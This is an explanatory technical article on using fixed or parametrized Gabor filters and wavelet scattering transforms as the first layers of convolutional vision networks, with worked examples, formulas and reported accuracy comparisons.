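# Gabor, wavelet-scattering and parametrized filter banks as interpretable front ends for vision networks

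## Early convolutions and three ways to specify them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes new arrays of numbers from earlier ones. The first stage, the front end, turns pixels into feature maps, arrays that record how strongly a local pattern appears at each position. The remaining layers, including the final classifier, form the head. In most networks, training sets the weights in both parts. Some designers instead fix the front end in advance, or restrict it to a formula with a few adjustable numbers, so that a person knows what it computes without studying the trained network. They usually use Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade towards the edges, or the wavelet scattering transform, a fixed cascade of similar filters at several sizes.

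### Convolution and frequency response

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, suppose a 5×5 greyscale image shows a bright vertical line on black, so that every row is 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and every row of a 3×3 kernel is −1, 0, 1. With the kernel in the top left corner, each of its rows contributes 9 and the sum is 27. One step to the right, the line lies under the zeros and the sum is 0. After another step, the line lies under the −1s and the sum is −27. The kernel fits in three positions across and three down, so the output is a 3×3 map in which every row is 27, 0, −27. If the line were horizontal, every output would be 0, because each row of the kernel would cover three equal pixels.

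Most networks follow a convolution with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the map becomes 27, 0, 0, which keeps the dark-to-bright edge but loses the bright-to-dark one. A second kernel with all signs reversed would keep the lost edge. The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step; a stride of 2 would give a 2×2 map in this example. The receptive field of an output value is the region of the image that can affect it, here 3×3 pixels, and it grows with each added layer whose kernels are larger than 1×1. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so a first-layer kernel normally has one grid of weights per channel and sums the three results. Each kernel produces one output channel.

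*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes the network now called AlexNet. Its first layer applies 96 kernels, each 11×11 pixels by three colour channels, with a stride of 4 pixels. Each kernel has 363 weights, so the layer has 34,848, out of about 60 million parameters in the network. A single value in the second convolutional layer already depends on a 51×51-pixel patch of the image.

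A convolution without its ReLU is linear, so its frequency response is a second complete description of the kernel. If the input is a grating, meaning parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, the output is a grating with the same orientation and spacing, but rescaled and shifted. The frequency response gives the scale factor and shift for every spacing and orientation. Since any image is a sum of gratings, this determines the output for every image. For the kernel above, the scale factor is $2|\sin\omega_x|\cdot|1+2\cos\omega_y|$, where $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in radians per pixel. A uniform grey area has frequency zero and gives 0. Vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels are amplified six times, the maximum, while stripes that alternate from one column to the next cancel completely. The kernel is called a band-pass filter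 because it passes a middle range of horizontal frequencies. The frequency response is no longer a complete description after the first ReLU, because the rectified response to a sum of gratings is generally not the sum of the rectified responses.

### What trained first layers contain

Many first-layer kernels of a trained network look hand-designed when plotted as small images. According to *Convergent Learning* (2015), which compared separately trained networks, the first layer of networks trained on natural images tends to learn oriented edge filters resembling Gabor filters, together with blobs of colour. AlexNet's kernels are the standard example. Several designers reasoned that if training keeps arriving at roughly the same filters, they might as well supply them. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) and *GaborNet* (2019) both give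 this reason for putting Gabor kernels into a CNN.

Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet, saw its success as strong evidence against designing vision systems by hand. They recall that before 2012 most computer vision researchers thought careful hand design was necessary. AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. A hand-written front end brings back part of the older approach, but only in the early convolutions, where the learned filters look familiar.

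Learned filters also resemble Gabor functions less closely than the phrase "Gabor-like" suggests. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to learned filters and found Gaussian-like blobs among the oriented filters unless a separate pre-filtering layer was added before them. Even with that layer, the paper's later analyses used only the 48 best-fitting filters. Colour is another mismatch. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) compared AlexNet with a Gabor version of itself and found blobs, edges and bars in both, but an ordinary kernel spans several channels and a kernel in the Gabor layer spans one. A single-channel Gabor kernel therefore cannot compare red with green, so a later layer has to do it.

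The filters may appear for reasons other than their usefulness for recognising objects. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the first layer's energy profile, which is the whole layer's sensitivity to each spatial frequency. They split the training images into small patches, extracted the patches' principal components (which for natural images are close to gratings) and averaged the squared response of all the filters to each component. Profiles from different random starting points peaked at middle frequencies and correlated at 0.97 or above on all three datasets they tabulated, but bore almost no relation to the profile of the untrained filters. Training the same networks on randomly assigned labels, which carry no information about the objects, gave nearly the same profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. When Chowers and Weiss froze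 the first layer at its random starting values, deep networks on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour images in ten classes) performed almost as well as before because the later layers compensated.

Their explanation comes from a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. If labels are uncorrelated with individual patch components, the filters' sensitivity $e_i$ to component $i$ after $t$ training steps is, apart from a small term left over from the starting values,

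$$e_i \propto \frac{|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t|}{\eta^2\lambda_i^2}\,\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that component in the images and $\eta$ is the step size. Early in training this is proportional to $\lambda_i$, which favours the low frequencies that dominate natural images. After very long training it approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which favours high ones. A network that stops somewhere in between ends up most sensitive to the middle. The class labels appear nowhere in the formula, and yet it correlates at about 0.9 or better with the profiles of real networks, including ones trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which AlexNet competed.

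The head evidently tolerates a wide range of inputs, which is encouraging for designers who want to keep the front end fixed. But if a network with Gabor filters performs as well as an ordinary one, that is weak evidence for Gabor filters in particular, because random filters could do about as well in the same place. The energy profile ignores any rotation of the filters among themselves, so it accounts for the range of frequencies but does not explain why individual filters become clean, oriented stripes.

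### Fixed, parametrized, or fixed with learned mixing

The designs differ in which parameters training can change. With fixed filters, the designer chooses the sizes and orientations and generates the kernels, and training changes only the layers after the front end. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) replace several early layers, rather than just the first, with a scattering transform and train a network on top. Because the transform is fixed, they can compute its outputs once and store them for the rest of training.

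Training adjusts the parameters of a parametrized filter but leaves its formula fixed. In *GaborNet*, the parameters are the frequency, orientation and phase of the filter's stripes and the width of the window around them. These four numbers determine all 121 weights of a single-channel 11×11 kernel. Training can rotate or widen the stripes, but it cannot turn the kernel into a corner detector.

The remaining design fixes every spatial pattern and learns how to combine them. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) uses fixed wavelet filters with learned 1×1 convolutions between them. A 1×1 convolution, usually called channel mixing, computes weighted sums of all channels at each position without using neighbouring positions.

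Even with that restriction, the layer can compute filters outside the fixed set. For example, adding the example kernel above to a copy of itself rotated by a quarter turn gives a diagonal edge detector with rows (−2, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Adding the two kernels' output maps gives exactly the same result as applying this new kernel to the image. So if no nonlinearity comes between the fixed filters and the mixing, an inspector can tell from the fixed filters which filters the layer could compute, but must read the learned weights to find out which ones it does compute.

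The table compares these designs with an ordinary layer. The counts are illustrative, based on a layer with AlexNet's dimensions, and exclude biases. They assume four settings per Gabor filter and, for the mixing design, 32 fixed patterns applied to each of the three colours.

| Design | Spatial patterns | What training may change in the layer | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free filters (ordinary CNN) | Learned | Every weight | 34,848 |
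| Fixed filters | Chosen beforehand | Nothing | 0 |
| Parametrized filters | Confined to a formula | The formula's settings | 384 |
| Fixed filters with channel mixing | Chosen beforehand | The weights that combine channels | 9,216 |

### What "transparent" can mean

Claims that such networks are interpretable conflate several properties. One is filter-level transparency, which means knowing exactly what each front-end filter computes. At the first layer this is a modest gain, because anyone with the weights of an ordinary CNN can also calculate the frequency response of its first-layer filters. The frozen random filters of Chowers and Weiss are known just as exactly, but knowing them offers little insight. A written-down filter has the further advantage of a short description that is available before training and the same for every copy of the network. This advantage grows when the specified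 part replaces several layers, since learned layers have no simple frequency response after the first ReLU. Oyallon and colleagues suggest that working out the precise operations of learned early layers may be intractable.

Training can erode this knowledge if it is allowed to change the front end. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish an interpretation that fits every setting of an architecture's parameters from one that depends on the particular values in a trained network. An architecture may copy the steps of a known algorithm and yet, after ordinary training, have parameters with no clear relation to that algorithm. To prevent this, they start from parameters that implement the algorithm exactly and limit how far training may move them. A Gabor formula is a more rigid constraint, because its orientation parameter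 still specifies an orientation whatever value training gives it.

Provable properties are statements about the front end that hold for every image. For the scattering transform, the outputs for two images are never further apart than the images, and a shift that is small compared with the averaging window changes the output little. Zarka and colleagues show that a ReLU loses no information if every kernel has a copy with reversed signs and the kernels together form an invertible transform, because subtracting one rectified output from the other restores the original value. Plotting the filters would not establish these properties. The properties also don't cover the head, which can turn a small difference in its input into a different label.

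Decision-level transparency means knowing why the whole network gave a particular output for a particular image. A doctor or a judge would normally want this from an explanation, and it depends on the head at least as much as on the front end. In a network of AlexNet's size, fixing the first layer sets about 0.06% of the parameters.

Researchers also distinguish models that are interpretable by construction from explanations produced after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can do serious harm, and that designers should instead build models that people can understand. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses the same distinction to classify methods for images. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language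 Models* (2026), a survey of language-model research, requires interpretable components to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Gabor and scattering front ends meet this requirement because everything the head receives goes through them. However, the requirement applies to components, while Rudin's argument concerns the whole model that makes the decision. A network with a specified front end and a large learned head is interpretable by construction only in its first stage, and inspecting the later stages requires the same after-the-fact methods as for any other CNN.

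For each design, the first question is how much accuracy it loses compared with a network of comparable size with free filters, and whether the specified filters contribute to the result, since random filters can also perform well. The second is what kind of transparency it provides, which may be known filters, a theorem about the features, or an account of the decision.

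## Gabor filters as the first layer

The formula for a two-dimensional Gabor filter multiplies a cosine wave, which makes the stripes, by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) window, which makes them fade. It gives the kernel weight at each pixel position $(x,y)$, counted from the centre of the kernel:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

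Here $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ is the distance across the stripes and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$ is the distance along them. The formula has five parameters:

- The orientation $\theta$ is the direction in which the wave runs. The stripes lie at right angles to it.
- The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- The Gaussian width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the stripes fade.
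- The aspect ratio $\gamma$ sets the shape of the window. A value below 1 makes the stripes long, and a value of 1 makes the window round.
- The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes under the window. At phase 0 a bright stripe sits in the centre and the filter detects lines. At a quarter of a cycle the centre falls between a bright and a dark stripe, and the filter detects edges.

These five parameters replace the 121 weights that an 11×11 free filter has for each input channel. Wang and Alkhalifah (2023), in *Learnable Gabor kernels in convolutional neural networks for seismic interpretation tasks*, compare five parameters with the $k^2$ weights of a $k \times k$ kernel. The reduction is small for a 3×3 kernel, which has only nine weights. Rivas and Rai (2023), in *Enhancing CNNs Performance on Object Recognition Tasks with Gabor Initialization*, argue that nobody could tell a Gabor filter of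 that size from a generic smoothing filter. The number of parameters varies between designs. *GaborNet* leaves out the aspect ratio because its windows are always round. Imamura and Arizumi (2021), in *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, use eight parameters, adding an amplitude and the two coordinates of the centre.

### A worked example

A Gabor filter with a width of 4 pixels, a wavelength of 8 pixels, an aspect ratio of 1 and a phase of 0 has the kernel $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/32}\cos(\pi x/4)$ when its wave runs horizontally. Its stripes are then vertical.

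Its frequency response follows from two facts about the Fourier transform. The transform of the Gaussian window is another Gaussian, $2\pi\sigma^2e^{-\sigma^2(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)/2}$, centred on frequency zero. Multiplying the window by a cosine of frequency $\omega_0=2\pi/\lambda$ splits that Gaussian into two half-height copies and moves them to $+\omega_0$ and $-\omega_0$ on the horizontal axis:

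$$G(\omega_x,\omega_y)=\pi\sigma^2\left[e^{-\sigma^2\left((\omega_x-\omega_0)^2+\omega_y^2\right)/2}+e^{-\sigma^2\left((\omega_x+\omega_0)^2+\omega_y^2\right)/2}\right]$$

In this example $\omega_0=\pi/4$, so $\sigma\omega_0=\pi$. A grating that matches the filter has frequency $(\omega_0,0)$. The first exponential equals 1 and the second is negligible, so the response is $\pi\sigma^2$, or about 50. A grating of the same wavelength at right angles has frequency $(0,\omega_0)$, which is equally far from both copies, so both exponentials equal $e^{-\sigma^2\omega_0^2}=e^{-\pi^2}$. The response relative to the peak is therefore $2e^{-\pi^2}\approx0.0001$.

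| Input | Response relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| Matching grating | 100% |
| Same wavelength, turned by 22.5° | 47% |
| Same wavelength, turned by 45° | 5.6% |
| Same wavelength, turned by 90° | 0.01% |
| Same orientation, wavelength 16 pixels | 29% |
| Same orientation, wavelength 4 pixels | 0.7% |
| Uniform grey | 1.4% |

These figures assume a kernel large enough to hold the whole window, about 25×25 pixels here. An 11×11 kernel cuts the window off five pixels from the centre, where it is still at 46% of its full height. The response to the grating at right angles then rises to about 0.8% of the response to the matching grating, and the response to uniform grey is about 13% of it, with the sign reversed. Anyone inspecting the filter should therefore calculate the frequency response from the cropped weights as well as from the formula. Morlet wavelets, the related filters used in the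 scattering transform, include a correction that removes the response to uniform grey.

### Building a bank

A Gabor filter responds to one orientation and a limited range of wavelengths, so a first layer needs a bank of them. The designer starts by spacing the orientations evenly over 180°, because stripes look the same after a half-turn. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* uses a very simple bank of six 5×5 kernels at 30° intervals.

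Alekseev and Bobe, who designed *GaborNet*, start from eight orientations and five wavelengths, which gives 40 combinations, and draw the phases at random. The wavelengths run from 4 to 16 pixels, each $\sqrt2$ times the last. They set the width to half the wavelength, so the filter in the worked example is one of theirs. Because width is proportional to wavelength, every filter is equally selective for orientation. A grating halfway between two neighbouring orientations still gives 83% of the peak response in both filters, so the bank also covers the orientations in between.

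The designer must also choose the overall scale of the filter weights. *Transfusion* (2019), a study of transfer learning for medical images, multiplies a synthetic Gabor bank by a single factor so that its weights are about as large as those of trained filters.

Designers must also decide how the filters handle colour. *Transfusion* repeats the same Gabor pattern in the red, green and blue channels, which is equivalent to filtering their sum. If the kernels stay fixed, the head cannot distinguish two colours with the same sum. Giving each channel its own Gabor filter preserves colour information, but the kernels are harder to describe because one might have vertical stripes in red and diagonal ones in green.

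Neither scheme supplies the colour-opponent blobs found in trained first layers, which have no stripes and might respond positively to red and negatively to green. To imitate one, a kernel would need a very long wavelength in every channel and opposite phases in red and green. The cosine is almost constant across the kernel at such a wavelength, so each channel's phase would set the weight of its colour. A single-channel Gabor filter also cannot represent corners, crosses or rings, because its stripes are straight and run in one direction, so the head has to assemble these patterns from several filters.

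### How gradients reach the parameters

A designer can keep the bank fixed or train its parameters. Training uses backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight in a network contributes to the error $L$. At each step, the program generates the 121 weights from the current parameters and convolves the image with them as usual. Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the error with respect to every weight, exactly as for a free filter. The chain rule converts these 121 numbers into one derivative for each parameter $p$:

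$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial L}{\partial g(x,y)}\,\frac{\partial g(x,y)}{\partial p}$$

For the wavelength, the second factor is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda}=\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda^2}\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\sin\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

In the worked example, the weight two pixels to the right of the centre is 0, and its derivative with respect to the wavelength is about 0.17. If raising that weight would reduce the error, that position contributes an increase to the wavelength update. But a longer wavelength also raises the weight two pixels to the left by the same amount and changes most of the others, so the update depends on the sum of the contributions from all 121 positions. Training can adjust each weight of a free filter separately, but it can change a Gabor filter only in ways that its five parameters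 allow, so the filter remains a Gabor filter however long training lasts.

The parameters can still take unhelpful values, such as wavelengths too short for the pixel grid to represent. Wang and Alkhalifah restricted the angle and wavelength of their filters to ranges they expected in seismic images. When they allowed angles of at most 30° either way, the network had trouble recognising a type of rock with steeply sloping layers, and a wider range improved the result. Freely learned filters have no single setting for imposing such a limit or tracing its effect.

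### Accuracy when the constraint lasts

Alekseev and Bobe compared ordinary CNNs with versions whose first layer remained a trainable Gabor bank. On 25,000 cat and dog photographs, the Gabor version reached 79.2% test accuracy after 90 epochs, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary network. On 250,000 photographs of faces showing five emotions, the Gabor version led by 2.7 points after five epochs and by 1.1 points after 45 (64.0% versus 62.9%).

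The largest test in *GaborNet* doesn't support the abstract's claim that the system outperformed common convolutional networks. On ImageNet, AlexNet with a Gabor first layer started behind the original, led by 2.3 points after 25 epochs, and finished at 56.01% against the original's 56.68%. These are top-1 scores, which count only the network's single best guess. On the training images, the Gabor version finished 1.1 points ahead, so the constraint did not reduce overfitting here.

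Alekseev and Bobe suggest that the Gabor layer doesn't help when images contain fewer Gabor-like features. That is hard to reconcile with the Gabor-like filters that the original AlexNet learns from ImageNet. More likely, over a million training images are enough for free filters to learn what the Gabor formula supplies in advance. The gain on cats and dogs was also measured against a weak baseline. Rivas and Rai's ordinary networks scored 88% to 89% on a dataset of the same name and size. *GaborNet* doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a point or less could be chance.

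Each epoch of constrained training took roughly 1.2 to 2 times as long because the program had to recalculate the filters, but Alekseev and Bobe report that the network reached a given accuracy 1.4 to 4 times faster overall.

### Gabor filters as a starting point

Other researchers use the formula only to set the initial weights, then let training change every weight freely. Rivas and Rai tested this on six datasets with 15×15 first-layer kernels, drawing their filters from the same 40 combinations as *GaborNet*. They ran ten experiments per initialization on each dataset and compared the results with Glorot initialization, a standard method for setting random weights. One Gabor version gave each colour channel its own filter, and another repeated one filter across all three. They also trained both versions with the first layer frozen. The table shows the gain or loss in percentage points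 relative to one of the random initializations.

| Dataset | Accuracy from random start | Separate Gabors, then free | Repeated Gabor, then free | Separate Gabors, frozen | Repeated Gabor, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats vs. Dogs | 88.4% | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −5.6 |
| Caltech 256 | 50.9% | +1.5 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
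| Stanford Cars | 23.3% | +12.9 | +16.3 | +9.2 | +16.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.8% | +1.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −3.9 |

With separate filters for each colour, a frozen layer did at least as well as a random start, but outside Stanford Cars the gains that remained were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the filters change. When the same filter was repeated for every colour, freezing the layer left the network unable to detect colour differences, and it lost 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 on Tiny ImageNet. It did no harm on Stanford Cars, perhaps because a car's colour has little to do with its model. Rivas and Rai did not test a frozen layer of random filters, which might have done about as well, judging from Chowers and Weiss's experiments.

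The large gain on Stanford Cars seems to come largely from the choice of kernel size. In a separate series of tests, Rivas and Rai trained a randomly initialized network with 7×7 kernels on images of the same size, and it reached 41.8%, compared with 39.5% for the best Gabor initialization with 15×15 kernels in the main experiment. Image size also matters. When they reduced Tiny ImageNet to 32×32 pixels, both Gabor initializations did worse than random initialization at all seven kernel sizes they tried.

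Structured initial filters may help even if they aren't Gabor functions. In *Pre-Warm*, Martnishn (2026) initialized half of the first-layer filters of a small CNN with patterns from the first batch of training images. Principal components of image patches improved accuracy over standard random initialization on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and k-means centroids (averages of groups of similar patches) did so on two sets of digit images. Martnishn did not test Gabor filters, so the experiment can't rank the methods, but this alternative adapts to the data and doesn't require choosing wavelengths.

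Initializing filters as Gabor functions helps someone inspecting the network much less than constraining them to remain Gabor functions. If training can change every weight, the formula is guaranteed to describe the filters only at the start. Checking whether it still applies requires fitting Gabor functions to the trained kernels and measuring the mismatch. The filters may not drift far. When Imamura and Arizumi replaced trained kernels with their closest Gabor fits and resumed ordinary training, the examples they plotted barely changed, but the procedure does not guarantee this for other networks. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) takes a related approach, putting a probability distribution on the Gabor parameters and drawing first-layer filters from it.

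The names of these methods don't reliably indicate which kind they are. Gabor convolutional networks still learn ordinary kernels, according to *Naive Gabor Networks for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2019). *GaborNet* describes them as learned layers modulated by a fixed Gabor bank. Descriptions in later papers can also mislead. Rivas and Rai cite *GaborNet* as an example of initializing several layers with Gabor filters, but in that paper Alekseev and Bobe used a single Gabor layer and constrained its filters to the Gabor formula throughout training.

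### Removing kernels

If a few parameters can describe a filter, a network may also need fewer filters. Imamura and Arizumi tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and ResNet-20. They enlarged the first-layer kernels from 3×3 to 7×7 and trained each network normally. Then they replaced each of these kernels with the closest Gabor filter from a grid of 490,000 parameter combinations. They continued training the network, but adjusted the eight Gabor parameters of each first-layer kernel instead of its individual weights. Finally, they removed the kernels with the smallest weights, stopping before accuracy fell by more than 0.2 points.

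The constraint made little difference to accuracy before any removal. VGG-16 scored 93.11% with Gabor training and 93.30% with ordinary retraining of the enlarged kernels, averaged over five runs. ResNet-20 scored 91.42% and 91.48%, respectively. The unmodified networks with 3×3 kernels did slightly better, at 93.44% and 91.89%, so most of ResNet-20's drop in accuracy came from the changes made to accommodate larger kernels.

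The number of removable kernels changed much more. They could remove 91% of the first-layer kernels from VGG-16 after Gabor training, compared with 55% after ordinary retraining. For ResNet-20, the shares were 75% and 21%. The amplitude parameter offers a plausible explanation, because one number can shrink an entire Gabor kernel to nothing, whereas a free 7×7 kernel has 49 separate weights. The paper is inconsistent about the VGG-16 result, however. Its abstract says that the layer needs 29.4 of its 192 kernels on average, which means removing 85%, not 91%. (The total is 192 because each of the 64 filters has one kernel per colour.)

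They then replaced the first five layers of ResNet-20 with two layers of larger kernels and constrained both to Gabor filters. They could remove 83% of the kernels in the first of these layers and 94% in the second, with 91.60% accuracy. The original ResNet-20 scored 92.38% after the same number of training runs.

Smaller banks are easier to inspect, since a person can examine 30 striped kernels more readily than 192. They also reduce computation and network size, mainly because the second layer receives fewer channels. In VGG-16, the 13 filters that survive on average take up about as much space as the original 64, because a 7×7 kernel has more than five times as many weights as a 3×3 kernel.

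### Tests in recent networks

Recent experiments mostly use small or specialised datasets. In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, Morita and Okuno (2026) put a fixed Gabor bank before three standard networks. They trained each network on greyscale images of ten objects from one camera distance and tested it on images from three others. AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest of the three, showed the clearest benefit, improving from 61.9% to 68.6% on average with their best bank, which combined two wavelengths and two phases. ResNet18 improved from 92.1% to 94.4% with the same bank but fell to 88.2% with a bank that had a single wavelength and phase. They found no significant difference for ResNet18 or for MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices.

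Other recent designs are for specialist data. *Improving Underwater Acoustic Classification Through Learnable Gabor Filter Convolution and Attention Mechanisms* (Domingos, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2025) applies trainable Gabor filters to underwater sound, and *A Lightweight Hybrid Gabor Deep Learning Approach* combines a Gabor bank with compact networks for medical images.

*FViT* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a vision transformer that uses trainable Gabor filters in place of self-attention, the mechanism transformers normally use to exchange information between all parts of an image. It reached 79.1% to 83.8% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, depending on network size, and beat its closest competitors in the smaller size classes by 0.2 to 0.4 points. But the Gabor filters come after several ordinary learned convolutions, so they are not applied directly to the pixels. Shi and colleagues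 also did not compare them with free kernels of the same size, so it is unclear whether the Gabor formula contributed to the accuracy.

No large-scale comparison of a Gabor first layer with an unconstrained one in a current CNN or vision transformer appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Work on VOneNets, a 2020 family of networks with fixed Gabor filters, was done at ImageNet scale, but it aimed at robustness and changed more than the filters. The ImageNet result in *GaborNet* is for a 2012 architecture whose 11×11 kernels have room for several stripes. FViT begins with 3×3 kernels, which a designer would have to enlarge to use a Gabor first layer.

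## The scattering transform step by step

The scattering transform convolves the image with a bank of wavelets (localised waves closely related to Gabor filters) and keeps only the magnitude of each response. It then passes the results through the same bank again and averages everything over small neighbourhoods. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) developed the theory, and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) used it to build image classifiers. The designer chooses the number of scales $J$ and the number of orientations $L$.

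### Morlet wavelets

A Morlet wavelet is a Gabor filter with a complex wave in place of the cosine and a correction for uniform grey:

$$\psi(u)=C_1\left(e^{i\xi\cdot u}-C_2\right)e^{-|u|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $u$ is a position in the kernel, $\xi$ gives the frequency and direction of the wave, $\sigma$ is the width of the window and $C_1$ sets the amplitude. Since $e^{i\xi\cdot u}=\cos(\xi\cdot u)+i\sin(\xi\cdot u)$, one wavelet contains two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, one for lines and one for edges.

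The constant $C_2$ makes the weights sum to zero, so uniform grey produces no response. Bruna and Mallat used a width of 0.85 pixels and a frequency of $3\pi/4$ radians per pixel, for which $C_2$ is about 0.13. Without $C_2$, uniform grey would produce about 13% of the response to a matching grating.

The rest of the bank consists of stretched and rotated copies:

$$\psi_{j,\theta}(u)=2^{-2j}\,\psi\!\left(r_{-\theta}\,\frac{u}{2^j}\right)$$

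where $r_{-\theta}$ is a rotation by $-\theta$ and $j$ runs from 0 to $J-1$. The wavelength doubles with each step in $j$, so these settings give 2.7, 5.3, 10.7 and 21.3 pixels for $J=4$. As in a Gabor bank, the orientations need to cover only a half-turn. A Gaussian blur $\phi_J$, whose width is proportional to $2^J$, collects the low frequencies that the wavelets miss.

### Orders 0 and 1

The order-0 coefficients are a blurred, shrunken copy of the image $x$:

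$$S^0x(u)=\big(x\star\phi_J\big)(2^Ju)$$

The star stands for convolution. The argument $2^Ju$ indicates subsampling, which keeps one value every $2^J$ pixels in each direction. At $J=3$, a 224×224 image becomes a 28×28 map. Subsampling after the blur loses little because neighbouring values are nearly equal, but the blur itself removes all fine detail.

The wavelets recover some of that detail. Suppose that part of the image shows vertical stripes 5.3 pixels apart, which match the wavelet with $j=1$ and the same orientation. Its response at each position is a complex number $a+ib$. If the stripes move sideways by one pixel, or 67.5° of their cycle, $a$ can drop from its maximum to 38% of it while $b$ grows. The modulus, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, stays the same. It measures how strong the stripes are and ignores exactly where each one lies. Averaging and subsampling the modulus gives the order-1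 coefficients:

$$S^1x(j_1,\theta_1,u)=\big(|x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\phi_J\big)(2^Ju)$$

Each combination of scale and orientation produces one such map, giving $JL$ maps in all. They resemble SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor that was popular before 2012 and records the strength of edges in each direction within a small neighbourhood.

If the program averaged the wavelet responses without taking the modulus, the result would be zero. The response to stripes swings equally far above and below zero, so its positive and negative halves cancel. Over the whole image the cancellation is exact:

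$$\int x\star\psi_{j,\theta}(u)\,du=\int x(u)\,du\int\psi_{j,\theta}(u)\,du=0$$

because the wavelet's weights add up to zero. In a window of limited size, the average is merely close to zero. Mallat notes that any linear operation on the responses gives zero if its result has to stay the same when the image moves. Some nonlinearity is therefore unavoidable.

Bruna and Mallat derive the modulus by requiring a nonlinearity that gives the same result whether a deformation comes before or after it, preserves the total energy (the sum of squared values), and never increases the distance between two inputs. Under a mild smoothness condition, only the modulus meets these requirements, apart from a constant factor of magnitude 1. Taking the absolute value of a real-valued filter's response would also prevent cancellation, but it creates a sharp kink wherever the response crosses zero. The modulus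 of a complex wavelet's response is mostly smooth, so averaging removes less of it.

### Order 2 and increasing scales

Order 1 gives the average strength of the stripes in each neighbourhood, but not how that strength varies within it. Suppose that the image contains the same 5.3-pixel stripes plus a fainter set 7.1 pixels apart. The two sets drift in and out of step, so the contrast of the combined pattern rises and falls every 21.3 pixels. The modulus of the $j=1$ response follows this rise and fall, but averaging at $J=4$ flattens it almost completely. The order-2 coefficients keep it by applying a second wavelet before the averaging:

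$$S^2x(j_1,j_2,\theta_1,\theta_2,u)=\Big(\big||x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\psi_{j_2,\theta_2}\big|\star\phi_J\Big)(2^Ju)$$

In this example, the wavelet with $j_2=3$ matches the 21.3-pixel variation.

The program computes only the paths on which the second scale is coarser than the first, $j_1<j_2$. Mallat explains why using two waves whose frequencies both lie in a wavelet's band. The modulus of the response oscillates at the difference between their frequencies, which is lower than either. At scale $j_1$ the band's width is proportional to $2^{-j_1}$, so the modulus contains little that varies faster than that, and a second wavelet at the same or a finer scale would give almost no response.

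Bruna and Mallat measured how much energy the remaining paths carry, using photographs from Caltech-101, a collection of object images, and a different family of wavelets built from cubic splines. Paths of increasing scale up to order 3 held between 98.9% and 99.96% of the energy, depending on $J$. They call these paths "frequency-decreasing" because a coarser scale means a lower frequency. At $J=3$, order 0 held 76.3%, order 1 21.9%, order 2 1.5% and order 3 0.02%. At $J=7$, order 1 held 73.4%, order 2 22.0% and order 3 3.6%, while order 0 had nothing left because they had subtracted each image's mean. Stopping at order 2 therefore discards very little energy at the small scales that hybrid networks use, though energy is only a rough guide to what a classifier needs.

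Each output channel of a scattering transform comes from a single chain of known filters, because the transform never sums over its input channels the way an ordinary convolutional layer does. Anyone can therefore identify a channel by its colour, scales and orientations.

### How many numbers come out

For each colour channel, the transform produces one order-0 map, $JL$ order-1 maps, and $L^2$ order-2 maps for each of the $J(J-1)/2$ pairs of increasing scales. A colour image therefore gives

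$$3\left(1+JL+\tfrac12J(J-1)L^2\right)$$

channels, each with $2^J$ times fewer positions in each direction. With $J=3$ and $L=8$, each colour has $1+24+192=217$ maps, which makes 651 channels at 28×28. With $J=4$, it has $1+32+384=417$ maps, which makes 1,251 channels at 14×14.

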